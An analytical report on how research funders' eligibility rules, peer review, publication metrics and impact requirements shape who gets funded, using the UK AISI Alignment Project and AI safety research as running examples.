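The Alignment Project took applications from people "affiliated" with an eligible organisation, which UK AISI defined as having an employment contract with the host for the duration of the funding. Most British and American doctoral students have no such contract, so they could join a team but not lead one. If a shortlisted proposal had a student in charge, officials planned to tell the team to put an employed colleague's name on it. The student's idea could therefore go forward only if a supervisor was willing to take responsibility for it.

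Universities in the Netherlands and Norway commonly employ their doctoral candidates. The programme was open worldwide, so a student in Oslo could have been eligible to lead while an equally good student in Oxford was not. UK AISI presumably didn't intend this difference.

The rule also affects researchers who already have doctorates. Someone with ten months left on a university contract could not lead an 18-month project without an extension. If the lead moved to another university, the funding agreement would end. ARIA, by contrast, lets a grant follow a researcher if ARIA and both organisations agree. Early-career researchers move more often than professors, so a strict rule hurts them more.

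### The £315,000 subsidy limit

The Subsidy Control Act 2022 restricts public help that could give one British business an advantage over its competitors. It exempts small sums, known as minimal financial assistance, of up to £315,000 over three financial years. UK AISI warned that organisations trading on a market might be ineligible if they had already received more than this. It added that the limit generally did not apply to universities and nonprofits.

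That is only a rule of thumb. ARIA explains in its guidance for applicants that whether an organisation counts as an enterprise under the Act depends on what it does, not on its legal form. A charity counts as one if it offers goods or services on a market, but only for that part of its work.

Suppose the evaluation nonprofit charges AI companies £40,000 to test a model before release. It would count as an enterprise when selling those tests. The limit could well apply to a grant for improving them, but probably not to a grant for studying why models behave differently when they recognise a test, if the results were published for anyone to use. Many projects would fall between the two, and a team of six is unlikely to have a lawyer who can advise on whether the limit applies.

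The new award also counts towards the total under the Act. An enterprise that had already received £200,000 could take only another £115,000 as minimal financial assistance. Even a business with no earlier grants could not receive £1 million, the top of the Alignment Project's usual range, in this way. A funder can give more, but it then has to assess the subsidy against the Act's other requirements. This may be one reason the programme offered companies investment from private funders in return for a share of the business.

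### Researchers without an institution

The Alignment Project's rules for independent researchers contradicted each other. Anyone without an employer did not meet its definition of affiliation. Yet in its answers to webinar questions, UK AISI invited independent researchers to apply and said it would normally match them with a host that could hold the money.

The application form made it hard for researchers without a host organisation to apply. According to the programme's guidance, applicants had to confirm that they had authority to apply on behalf of an eligible organisation before continuing, and then give its registration number. A researcher still waiting for officials to find a host had neither. UK AISI published the webinar answers on 13 August 2025, the last day for asking questions, so applicants had little chance to ask about this problem. A cautious researcher could easily have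 given up, although officials had promised to decide case by case and may have made exceptions.

The eligibility rules for the UK AI Safety Institute's Systemic AI Safety Grants became stricter between announcement and launch. The institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (May 2024) asked that researchers be "associated with" a host organisation. By the time the call opened, its *Systemic AI Safety Grants* guidance required the host to employ them. An honorary fellow of a university would have met the earlier requirement but not the later one.

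Unaffiliated researchers can still work on other people's grants. NSF allowed paid consultants in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and the Alignment Project let hosts pay individual consultants as collaborators. But a consultant usually works on someone else's question, and an unaffiliated researcher may have left a job to pursue their own.

ARIA's standard agreement for individuals working outside any organisation protects public money in another way, by requiring an independent accountant's report on the spending, which the grant can pay for. ARIA (2024) invited individuals to apply to a Safeguarded AI call on uses of the technology. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing for another call in the programme mentions an interest in early-career researchers as project leads.

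Accountability does not strictly require an employer, but an employer makes it cheaper. A university spreads the cost of its finance office over thousands of grants, while an independent researcher's accountancy fee could take a noticeable share of a £30,000 award. For small grants, a funder might do better to approve a few host organisations in advance and publish their names, so that independent researchers could find one before applying.

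### Applicants from abroad

The four programmes treat foreign applicants and partners differently. NSF accepted proposals only from organisations in the United States, and its general rules allow payments to a foreign partner only if the applicant shows why the partner is essential and why the partner's own country can't pay. The systemic grants required a British lead but let up to 30 per cent of a grant's cost go to partners abroad. An ordinary research council grant normally requires the lead to live in the UK during the project. The Alignment Project accepted researchers based in any country, subject to checks for problems such as money laundering.

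The case for funding foreign researchers is stronger in AI safety than in most applied research. If a team in Nairobi finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, people in Britain benefit as soon as AI companies adopt it, whereas a subsidy for a foreign battery factory mostly helps the country that gets the factory. Taxpayers could still reasonably object to funding work abroad that their own universities might have done. The Alignment Project could avoid some of that objection because part of its money came from foreign governments, philanthropies and companies.

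ARIA normally expects more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK, but makes exceptions if foreign work would increase a programme's overall benefit.

Public funders in the EU, Canada and Japan apply other tests. The EU's Horizon Europe programme, which ran a call on "explainable and robust AI" in 2024, normally requires at least three independent organisations, each from a different member or associated country, with at least one from a member state. An American university can join such a group but usually has to pay its own costs. For subjects that affect the EU's security or strategic interests, officials may exclude outside organisations. The evaluation nonprofit could take part if it found two partners abroad, but that would be difficult with a staff of six.

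Since 2024, Canada's federal research agencies have applied a policy on sensitive technology research to grants that would advance a listed technology, including AI. They refuse such a grant if any researcher named in the proposal is affiliated with or funded by one of about 100 listed foreign institutions with links to military or state security bodies. A Canadian professor could therefore lose a grant because a co-investigator holds an honorary post at one of these institutions, even if the project is about making AI safer.

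Japan's PRESTO scheme, which funds individuals, opened a research area on trustworthy AI in 2020. Foreign nationals could apply if they did the research in Japan. The Japan Science and Technology Agency, which runs the scheme, could employ a successful applicant who had no institution. This arrangement lets unaffiliated researchers apply, but the agency has to take on the duties of an employer.

### Limits on the number of applications

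NSF let universities submit as many Safe Learning-Enabled Systems proposals as they liked, but each person could take part in only one per deadline, even as a consultant. If five teams wanted the same expert on verifying neural networks, only one could include that person. The systemic grants let someone lead one proposal and co-lead another. The Alignment Project set no limit, so long as each proposal was distinct.

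UKRI's *Demand management for funding applications* (September 2026) describes caps on the number of applications a university may submit as a last resort, after measures such as short outline applications. UKRI usually announces a cap when a call opens, but in exceptional cases may add one later if too many applications arrive. A capped university has to choose among its own researchers before UKRI sees any proposals, so an unusual idea may fail because colleagues in other departments didn't understand it.

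Limiting how many applications each organisation may submit need not hurt small ones. In a call for projects to turn research into products, UKRI (2026) allowed up to four applications from each university that had entered more than 2,000 staff in the 2021 national research assessment, and one from any organisation that had not taken part. A six-person nonprofit could therefore have submitted far more applications per head than Oxford.

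Caps based on past success are riskier for organisations that submit few proposals. According to its *Discovery science* page, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) limits how many applications an organisation can submit if it wins less than 20 per cent of the time, in some cases to one per round. A success rate is a poor guide to quality when it is based on few proposals. If every proposal had a 20 per cent chance, an organisation that submitted four would have about a 41 per cent chance of winning nothing.

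The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much of Britain's computer science, tried limiting repeatedly unsuccessful applicants to one application over the following year. The rule covered people who, over two years, had both a success rate below 25 per cent and at least three proposals rejected early or ranked in the bottom half. EPSRC's *Unsuccessful applicants and resubmissions* reports that applications fell by 35 per cent, from 5,052 in 2008–09 to 3,263 in 2009–10, and stayed at about that level.

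The fall is too large and too early for the restriction alone to explain it. EPSRC dates the restriction from 1 April 2010, just after the year applications fell. It had announced its plans a year earlier, when Times Higher Education's *Serial failures barred from further bidding for grants* (2009) reported that they would affect up to 250 people. For the restriction alone to explain the fall, each of those people would have had to account for seven missing proposals. Other researchers probably held back for fear of being restricted later, and EPSRC introduced further rules at the same time. The figures also don't show whether the missing proposals were weak. EPSRC paused the policy in May 2023 and later extended the pause indefinitely.

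Critics worry about how limits on resubmitting proposals affect careers. In Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*, one argues that these limits ignore how often luck decides who gets funded. UKRI replied that reviewers come under extra pressure when applicants use them to improve a proposal over several attempts. Both points are fair, and UKRI's is stronger when a call attracts hundreds of proposals.

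### Money reserved for early-career scientists

None of the four programmes reserved money for early-career researchers. Many funders in other fields do, and economists and sociologists have studied the people who compete for that money.

In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared recent PhDs in the Netherlands who narrowly won or missed an early-career grant. Over the next eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further research funding as the others. The two groups had almost identical review scores, so a difference in talent is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap arose partly because people who missed out stopped applying for other grants.

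*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Those who missed were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but the ones who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. The departure of weaker scientists did not fully explain this difference.

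Both studies are good evidence that an early grant affects who stays in a field, but they provide little evidence about which questions those people study. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) is more relevant to that question. It found that younger biomedical researchers were more likely to build on recent ideas. If the same holds in AI safety, reserving money for young researchers might shift the field towards newer problems. But the paper studied publications rather than a funding rule, and a young scientist who has to please a grant panel may become more cautious.

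A proper test would compare similar fields, or the same field in different years, with and without reserved money. There appears to be no good study of this kind for AI safety, or for the rules on employment, new nonprofits and foreign applicants. The AI Security Institute could start by publishing how many Alignment Project applicants were students, independent researchers or young organisations, and how many of each it rejected as ineligible. In its next grant programme, it could also experiment with letting doctoral students lead the smallest projects, with the university still holding the money.

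## Judging excellence

After officials remove ineligible proposals, reviewers decide which of the rest deserve funding. Most public funders say they look for excellence. They judge it from the proposal, from the applicant's past work or, when they fund whole universities, from what the staff have published.

In peer review, a funder asks several researchers who know the subject to read and mark each proposal. A panel usually compares the marks, debates the close cases and ranks the proposals. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, has an unusually simple rule that scientific excellence is the only criterion. Its reviewers judge the excellence of both the applicant and the project, so a strong idea from someone with a thin record can still lose.

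Governments that fund whole universities judge past work instead. Some count publications and pay by formula. The UK asks panels of academics to grade work that departments have chosen to submit. According to Hole (2017), publications and other outputs made up 65 per cent of a department's score in the 2014 exercise, impact outside academia 20 per cent, and research environment 15 per cent. University managers then hire and promote with the next exercise in mind, so a national scoring rule can affect researchers who have never applied for a grant.

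Suppose a small team has built a test that catches AI models deliberately underperforming. It has published one conference paper, a software package that two government institutes use, and a long forum post about when the test fails. A reviewer could judge all three in an afternoon, but the team would score zero under a formula that counted only journal articles.

### Australia's publication formula

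In the mid-1990s, the Australian government began distributing some research money to universities by a formula based on graduate students, research income and publications. Butler notes in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (2003) that many universities passed the money down to the departments, or even the individuals, who had earned it. An academic at such a university could therefore expect a reward for each additional paper, regardless of how many people read it.

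In a companion paper from the same year, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler reported that the country's share of papers in a large journal database had risen by 25 per cent in a decade. Meanwhile, Australia fell from sixth to tenth of 11 developed countries in citation impact, which measures how often other researchers cite a country's papers. Butler compared two universities that had managed research differently and concluded that the main cause of the increased share was a culture of evaluation that rewarded quantity.

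Between 1995 and 2000, the number of Australian papers in the least prestigious quarter of journals doubled, while the number in the top half rose by only 20 per cent, according to Lab Online's *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can*. This can lower a country's average without anyone doing worse research. At these rates, a university that published 100 papers in the top half of journals and 20 in the bottom quarter would add 20 papers to each group, and its average would fall.

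The dates are a problem for Butler's explanation, because Australia had already dropped to tenth by 1993, before the government paid out any money under the formula. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) recounts Butler's later reply that universities had known the formula was coming and adjusted early. That is plausible, since managers read policy papers, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any change in the years before the formula could count as a response to it.

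Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding*, repeated Butler's analysis with longer data series and found instead that both the quantity and the quality of Australian research had improved after the government introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also had trouble reproducing the decline Butler reported with a reconstruction of the original data.

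Neither side could compare Australia with an otherwise identical country that had no formula, so the improvement van den Besselaar and colleagues found may also have had other causes. But the Australian case is too uncertain to support the common claim that paying for publications ruins research.

Norway's government also rewarded publications, but paid more for those in a higher tier of outlets. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch found no fall in impact there and no shift towards weaker journals, according to the review *Science of science* (2022). If the difference between the two countries is real, a funder could avoid some of the damage by weighting publications for quality, but somebody would have to decide which outlets belong in the higher tier.

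### Journal lists in economics and business

From 1992, the UK's funding councils distributed over 90 per cent of their research money according to the grades that subject panels gave to departments. In *The UK research assessment exercise and the narrowing of UK economics*, Lee, Pham and Gu (2012) studied what happened to heterodox economists, who work outside the discipline's mainstream theory, over the four assessment exercises between 1992 and 2008.

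Many economists believed that the panel favoured the 27 core journals that an economist named Diamond had listed in 1989. The panel never adopted the list, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that panel members simply looked journals up in it. But departments that submitted more articles from these journals tended to receive higher grades, and heads of department noticed this pattern.

| Measure | Start | End |
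|---|---|---|
| Share of all submissions from the 27 journals | 18% (1992) | 39% (2008) |
| Share of submitted journal articles from the 27 journals | 31% (1992) | 44% (2008) |
| Journal articles as a share of all submissions | 53% (1992) | 91% (2008) |
| Heterodox work as a share of all submissions | 3.2% (1992) | 1% (2008) |
| English universities submitting work to the economics panel | 46 (1992) | 28 (2008) |

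Part of the rise in the first row came from departments submitting fewer books and chapters, since the share among journal articles alone grew more slowly. Between 1996 and 2012, the number of heterodox economists fell by 70 per cent in departments with a research grade but rose by nearly 240 per cent outside economics departments. Many heterodox economists, then, continued in their subject but worked where the economics panel would not judge them.

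Lee and colleagues describe how this could reinforce itself. The panel's chair took most nominations for members from the Royal Economic Society, which consulted heads of department. Of the 30 people who served, 28 were mainstream economists. They judged work by the standards of their own field. Departments hired people who met those standards, and the next panel later came from those departments.

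Lee's argument is persuasive on how a panel can come to resemble the departments it rewards, but weaker on how much effect the assessment had. Lee was a heterodox economist with a stake in the matter, and made no comparison with a country that lacked such an exercise. Mainstream economics might have gained ground anyway because students and employers asked for it.

A journal list can also make work that crosses disciplines look worse. In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011) compared three British centres for innovation studies, which mix economics, sociology and engineering, with three leading business schools. They scored the papers each had published from 2006 to 2010 on a ranking that business schools use, with 1 for the lowest class of journal and 5 for the highest.

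| Unit | Type | Average journal score | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Innovation studies | 2.82 | 2.69 |
| Sussex | Innovation studies | 2.65 | 5.11 |
| Manchester | Innovation studies | 2.54 | 3.50 |
| Imperial College | Business school | 3.36 | 5.30 |
| Warwick | Business school | 3.01 | 2.91 |
| London Business School | Business school | 3.92 | 5.04 |

All three business schools scored higher than all three innovation centres. But other researchers cited papers from Sussex about as often as those from London Business School, and papers from Manchester more often than those from Warwick. The 21 journals in the top class were mostly about management, business and finance, so even a good paper on energy policy would have been hard to publish in them.

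Many papers from the innovation centres did not count at all. Only 43 per cent of Edinburgh's were in journals on the list, compared with 93 per cent of London Business School's. Rafols and colleagues point out that a researcher who needs four listed papers may have to write eight, or change what they write about.

Most of the team, including Rafols, worked at the Sussex centre. The citation results also depend on the method. When the team adjusted for how often papers in each field are usually cited, Imperial and London Business School moved slightly ahead of Sussex, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they gave less weight to citations from papers with long reference lists, Edinburgh came first. Six units are too few to measure a general bias, but they show that the same department can look quite different when judged by a journal score than by a citation count.

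### How reviewers mark unusual proposals

Human reviewers could in principle correct for these problems, because they can read the work. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested how reviewers behave in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 senior and junior faculty members, who gave a total of 2,130 marks from 1 to 10. Evaluators did not know who had written a proposal or who else was marking it.

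To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords. The team then counted the pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal linking insulin to diabetes would score very low, and one linking insulin to an unrelated tissue might score high.

On a straight-line estimate that held other features constant, the most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, a large gap when the average score was 5.7. Nearly all of the gap came from the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, slightly more novelty raised the score, so reviewers seem to like new ideas up to a point.

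Boudreau and colleagues could randomise who read a proposal but not how novel it was. They controlled for factors including the applicants' publications and citations, which limited this part of the analysis to 689 marks for which they had that information. They acknowledge that very novel proposals may really be worse on average. A reviewer may be right to mark down an odd combination of ideas because most such combinations fail, even if the funder would have gained from a few of the exceptions.

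The result for expertise is firmer because it rests on random assignment. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest away, probably because they saw more of its flaws. In a simulated ranking based only on the closest experts, proposals moved by more than 30 places on average.

This matters for a funding call that covers many fields. An interpretability proposal might go to reviewers who know why earlier attempts failed, and a proposal to apply auction theory to AI agents to reviewers who know little about auctions. If the medical result carries over, the interpretability team would get lower marks for equally good work. A funder could limit this effect by comparing each proposal only with others that the same reviewers have read.

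Proposals that combine fields face a further difficulty. *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to the Australian Research Council's main scheme for basic research over five years. Applicants had to choose field codes from a list of 1,238 and say how much of the project belonged to each field they chose. The team scored each proposal from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even mix of very distant fields. Biology with art would score higher than biochemistry with genetics.

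Their equation implies that the chance of funding fell from about 20 per cent at the bottom of this scale to 15 per cent at the top. The pattern held in nearly all fields, and remained when Bromham and colleagues accounted for the applicants' institutions and the number of investigators. Their data included every rejected proposal as well as the funded ones, which avoided a weakness of many funding studies. But they could not measure the quality of the proposals. Interdisciplinary proposals may have failed more often because no reviewer understood the whole project, or because the applicants had not yet learned to work together.

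The ERC invites high-risk research and says that only excellence counts. In a 2022 working paper, Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan measured the novelty of applicants' earlier papers by whether they drew on unusual combinations of journals. Applicants with a history of highly novel work were less likely to win grants, mainly if they were early in their careers. An excellence-only rule has the advantage of keeping politics out of the choice, but reviewers still have to decide what excellence means, and they may prefer work that looks safe without saying so.

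### Whether good marks predict good research

Peer review is still useful. In their 2015 paper *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with review scores one standard deviation worse produced 7 per cent fewer publications, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer related patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, so reviewers learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from a CV.

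That is probably the best evidence for peer review, and it comes from a far larger sample than the experiment by Boudreau and colleagues. The two results are compatible, since reviewers may rank ordinary proposals fairly well and still undervalue the most unusual ones. Li and Agha could also observe only funded projects, so they could not say what the rejected ones would have produced. Citations and patents are imperfect measures too, because a paper that confirms what a field already believes may gain citations faster than one that challenges it.

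Scores are also much less informative near the funding line, where a panel has to choose between proposals it likes about equally. Much can depend on these small differences. In the Dutch early-career grants that Bol and colleagues studied, a narrow win led to far more funding later. Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade* reports that later panels rated the winners more highly, and that 60 per cent of winners entered future contests, compared with 40 per cent of those who had just missed out. The winners were also 1.5 times as likely to have become full professors.

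A panel that treats an earlier grant as proof of ability may therefore be rewarding luck. Bol questioned whether funders should use past funding as a criterion at all, and suggested that they encourage near-winners to reapply (University of Amsterdam, 2018). The advice on near-winners looks especially sound, because work at other funders suggests that past winners' advantage comes more from who applies again than from biased reviewers. Funders would only have to add a sentence to their rejection letters to follow it.

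### How AI safety work fares under these rules

Much of the AI safety field can meet conventional funders' standards of excellence. Computer scientists regard the leading machine-learning conferences as equal to good journals, and safety researchers publish there regularly. Redwood Research's main paper on AI control appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, and a paper on AI debate won one of that year's best paper awards. A professor with a few such papers has the record that an NSF panel expects.

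Preprints are not much of a handicap in computer science, where nearly everyone posts them, and the UK's 2014 research assessment accepted working papers. Software is harder to judge. A widely used testing tool may have taken more skill to produce than a paper, but to judge it a reviewer has to look at the code or find out who uses it, and a busy reviewer may do neither.

Evaluation reports and forum posts are probably at the greatest disadvantage. An organisation that tests a new model for dangerous abilities has to publish its results within weeks for them to be useful, and the model may be out of date before a journal finds reviewers. Some of the field's influential conceptual work first circulated on forums, where other specialists criticised it in public. A panel member from outside the field can't easily tell such a post from a confident amateur's. Reviewers have good reason to be careful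 with forum posts, because specialist readers often share the writer's assumptions and may miss the same mistakes.

Research that mixes disciplines is at a disadvantage mainly when the panel judging it belongs to one of them. Publishing an excellent alignment paper at a machine-learning conference may not help an economist get promoted in a department that cares about 27 economics journals. The Alignment Project can pay for the economist's time but cannot control how the department judges the results, so a young researcher without a permanent job might sensibly decline its funding.

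The effect of novelty is harder to predict. Alignment proposals may combine ideas that have never appeared together, such as cryptographic proofs and chatbot behaviour. Evidence from medical research suggests reviewers would give the most unusual of these lower scores. But as more people publish on such combinations, they will stop being unusual, and proposals to study them could benefit from the mild preference for novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found among ordinary proposals. No one appears to have measured how AI safety proposals score against others in the same competition.

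### The Alignment Project's five tests

UK AISI did not ask Alignment Project applicants to be excellent in general. It asked assessors to apply five tests to each expression of interest:

- **Relevance:** the research must fit the project's objectives and address a well-defined problem.
- **Feasibility:** the plan must have clear objectives and methods, and be realistic for the time and budget.
- **Innovation:** the idea must be original and go beyond incremental improvements.
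- **Actionability:** the work must have tangible outputs and a route to people who could use them.
- **Capacity:** the team must have the expertise and track record to deliver, with a reasonable budget.

An application had to pass all five, although some of the funders could add scoring methods of their own. Adding up marks can give a different result. A brilliant idea with a doubtful plan might get 10 for innovation and 4 for feasibility, and its total would beat that of a competent proposal with 6 for each. If proposals needed at least 5 for each, only the competent one would pass.

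Pass-or-fail tests don't necessarily help unusual research. The innovation test should help by removing proposals that merely extend old work, but the feasibility test gives cautious assessors a reason to reject the most ambitious ones. Requiring five passes also raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound proposal. If such a proposal had a 90 per cent chance of passing each test, and the verdicts were independent, it would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time.

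The tests can't have decided every case, because a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose if too many proposals pass. When applicants asked which criteria mattered most, UK AISI said it assessed expressions of interest "holistically". Those with clear relevance, feasibility and practical impact were most likely to be shortlisted, provided they were also novel and technically sound. This sounds closer to ordinary expert judgement than to a checklist. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so someone who failed on feasibility alone would not have known what to fix.

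The programme was more flexible about evidence. Applicants could list up to five earlier outputs from their team, including preprints, patents and products. They could also deliver code, simulations or prototypes instead of papers. The team with the test for underperforming models could have listed its software as well as its conference paper. The form did not mention forum posts, though nothing in the guidance excluded them.

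Newcomers still faced an obstacle, because the institute told career changers who asked whether they could apply that approval was less likely without evidence of having delivered work in the field. A funder can fairly ask for some proof of ability before awarding £500,000, but for a £50,000 project it could reasonably accept a small working demonstration instead of a track record.

The institute also let its own research sponsors judge the expressions of interest, then used a separate panel for full proposals so that nobody would assess a proposal they had helped to improve. This protects the final decision from favouritism. But the sponsors made the larger cut, using a form that allowed 500 words for the problem and the proposed solution. That limit is harder on applicants with unfamiliar ideas, which take more words to explain.

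### Narrative CVs and lotteries

Funders have tried to rely less on publication lists by asking for narrative CVs, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose. UKRI asks applicants what they have contributed to knowledge, to the development of other people, to the research community and to wider society. Under contributions to knowledge, an applicant who evaluates AI systems could explain that three governments had adopted their testing tool, which a list of journal articles would not show.

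Narrative CVs suit AI safety researchers well, at least in principle. They also reward people who write persuasively in English and have time to do it, and reviewers may still look up the applicant's publications. Most assessments of the format so far have asked applicants and reviewers for their opinions. There is little good evidence on whether narrative CVs change who wins funding. A funder could test this by giving two panels the same proposals with different kinds of CV.

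Funders can use a partial lottery when reviewers can't tell good proposals apart. Reviewers remove those that fall below a standard, and the funder draws winners at random from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. In a survey of its applicants, 63 per cent accepted a lottery for those grants, but only 40 per cent accepted one for other kinds. The British Academy began a similar trial in 2022 for small grants in the humanities and social sciences, and has since reported a more varied group of applicants. Applicants knew about the lottery in advance, so it may have encouraged people to apply who expected to lose under the old system, but other changes over the same years could also have contributed.

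Lotteries are most useful for limiting the advantage that Bol and colleagues found, because an applicant who narrowly misses out has no reason to take a bad draw as a judgment of their ability. They help very novel research less, since reviewers still decide which proposals enter the draw. In the Alignment Project, a lottery among the shortlisted proposals would not have helped the much larger number already rejected. A funder worried about losing unusual ideas would have to hold the draw earlier, for instance to fill a few shortlist places from proposals on which the assessors strongly disagreed.

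## Requiring economic impact or an outside partner

Many funders also consider how research benefits people outside universities. Some ask applicants to describe the benefits they expect, while others score universities on the benefits of their past research. Some will pay only if a company or another organisation contributes money, staff time or at least its name.

Suppose a university team has a method for catching AI models that hide their reasoning. To show expected benefit, the team could write a page about the regulators and hospitals that might use the method. To score for past impact, its university would have to wait until somebody had used the method and then collect proof. If the funder required a partner, the team would have to sign up a company before applying, and a company could refuse if its own model might do badly.

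### The Coburn amendment

In early 2013, NSF was spending about $10 million a year on political science. Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, first proposed ending the programme and moving $7 million of the money to the National Cancer Institute, according to The Monkey Cage's *Political Science, NSF Funding, and the National Interest* (2013). He then settled for restricting it. The U.S. Congress' *113th Congress Public Law 6*, a spending law, limited the programme to projects that NSF's director certified as "promoting national security or the economic interests of the United States". The director had to publish a reason for each certification, and NSF could spend any leftover money on other sciences.

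Coburn's spokesman told the journal Science that political science did not deserve the same investment as the hard sciences, which would do more for the country's competitiveness. He cited a study of the Senate filibuster as an example of waste. The Monkey Cage, a political science blog, published a mock justification of a filibuster study as a service to the economy and national security. A willing official could have accepted a quite similar justification.

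To comply with the amendment, NSF planned to keep its usual review for roughly 200 waiting proposals and add a second panel to apply Coburn's two criteria, Science (2013) reported in June. Programme officers would consider both sets of reviews. In July, NSF cancelled its August call for political science proposals. It blamed budget uncertainty on its website, according to Scientific American's *NSF Cancels Political Science Funding* (2013), but its other social science calls went ahead, so the amendment is the more likely reason. John Aldrich, a political scientist at Duke University, thought officials might be saving the money until the restriction expired.

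The number of regular awards, including workshops, fell from 39 in 2012, the year before the amendment, to eight in fiscal year 2013, then rose to 33 in 2014. These figures come from two American Political Science Association (APSA) reports, *2012 National Science Foundation Political Science Program Awards* (2013) and *2013 and 2014 National Science Foundation Political Science Program Awards* (2015). The 2012 figure combines 32 regular awards and seven workshops because the later lists count them together. The 2012 report also gives a total of 68 new projects, but that seems to include other kinds of grant. Grants for doctoral research fell from 30 to 14 and then returned to 30.

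Some of this drop was a delay, because NSF pushed several 2013 awards into 2014. But the programme made only 41 regular awards and workshops over the two years combined, and at the 2012 rate it would have made 78. It spent about $9.7 million in 2014, close to its normal budget, so most of the shortfall probably came in 2013. Government-wide budget cuts in spring 2013 may explain part of the shortfall.

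There is much less evidence that the amendment changed what political scientists studied. The eight awards in 2013 included data on military disputes between countries and a study of health care for female veterans, both easy to defend under the new rule. They also included workshops on voting technology and on politics and genetics. Eight awards are too few to show a pattern, and NSF did not publish the proposals it turned down.

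Jane Mansbridge of Harvard said she would not apply in the January 2014 competition because she did not expect her proposal on negotiation to meet the criteria, according to Scientific American's *Social Scientists Hit Back at NSF Grant Rules*. But political scientists at Brown University told The Brown Daily Herald that the rule had not yet affected them (*Restrictions NSF funded political science research repealed*, 2014).

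President Obama signed a spending law without the amendment on 17 January 2014, according to AERA's *Appropriations Bill Restores Some Education Research Funding* (2014). That was two days after the political science programme's usual January deadline, so anyone who had stayed away because of the rule may have missed a competition in which it no longer applied. APSA's *Washington Insider* (2014) reports that, to help get the rule repealed, APSA hired a lobbying firm with personal connections to the senator who chaired the committee responsible for NSF's budget.

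The House later went further, passing a bill that would have required NSF to determine that every grant was in the national interest, as the law firm Wiley explains in *House Passes Bill Requiring NSF to Certify Grants*. The law Congress eventually enacted, *114th Congress Public Law 329*, reaffirmed merit-based peer review instead.

### What political scientists said they would change

In 2019 NSF replaced its political science programme with two new ones, partly to reduce hostility from Congress. The Security and Preparedness Program covered conflict and security, and the Accountable Institutions and Behavior Program covered subjects such as voting and public policy. Moustafa, in *Political Science at the NSF*, asked 189 past grant winners what they would do if they sought money for the same projects under the new descriptions. The published percentages imply that about 101 replied.

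| What they would do with the same project | Approximate number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Apply without changing it | 45 | 45% |
| Apply, changing only the framing | 31 | 31% |
| Apply, changing both framing and substance | 12 | 12% |
| Not apply to either programme | 13 | 13% |

Going by these answers, more than twice as many people would relabel their research as would change it, and about as many would drop out as would change it. Few studies of funding rules distinguish between these responses.

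But the researchers were only imagining an application. They had all won grants under the old programme, and people who disliked the reform may have been more willing to answer. Some who expected to change only the framing might also have changed the research once a reviewer asked what the project would do for national security.

### Past impact and promised impact in the UK

The UK has tried both assessing the past impact of research and requiring predictions of its future impact. Since 2014, its national research assessment has included case studies of impact outside academia. By 2021 they counted for 25 per cent of a department's score, up from 20. Each case study must give evidence that research done at the university led to a particular benefit. The rules accept economic benefits as well as effects on public policy, health, culture and the environment.

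That breadth helps AI evaluation research, because a university could build a case study around a widely used testing tool if it had also published sound research behind the tool. Alignment theorists would find this harder, because a proof that a training method prevents deception might be important in ten years but have no users at the time of the assessment.

Preparing the case studies is also expensive. RAND Europe estimated that universities spent £55 million on the impact part of the 2014 exercise.

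Researchers may not deserve all the credit for a change in policy. RSE's *Rethinking Policy Impact* (2022), a review for Scotland's national academy, describes several theories of how research and politics interact. In one, politicians pick findings that suit them and ignore the rest. If that is right, a score for policy impact partly rewards researchers for agreeing with the government. An AI safety report published just before a minister wanted a new law would score very well, while an equally good report might score badly under a minister who had promised to cut regulation.

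The UK research councils also made applicants predict impact. Every proposal had to include an impact summary and a "Pathways to Impact" statement, as *Selling Impact* (2016) explains. UKRI dropped the separate statements in 2020, saying that applicants should consider impact throughout a proposal instead.

For *Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (2017), Jenn Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed 50 academics in the UK and Australia about impact statements. Many admitted exaggerating, or said that everyone did. *Impact sensationalism* (2016), their summary of the study, quotes a British professor as saying, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Another did not believe the claims in these statements but thought they helped win funding. An Australian lecturer considered the exaggeration imaginative storytelling rather than lying.

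The British rules let applicants who could see no route to impact use the statement to explain why, so nobody had to invent one. The interviewees evidently did not trust this option, and they disagreed about whether reviewers cared about impact at all. Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, replied that only a small number of proposals overstated their impact and that expert reviewers could spot the implausible ones.

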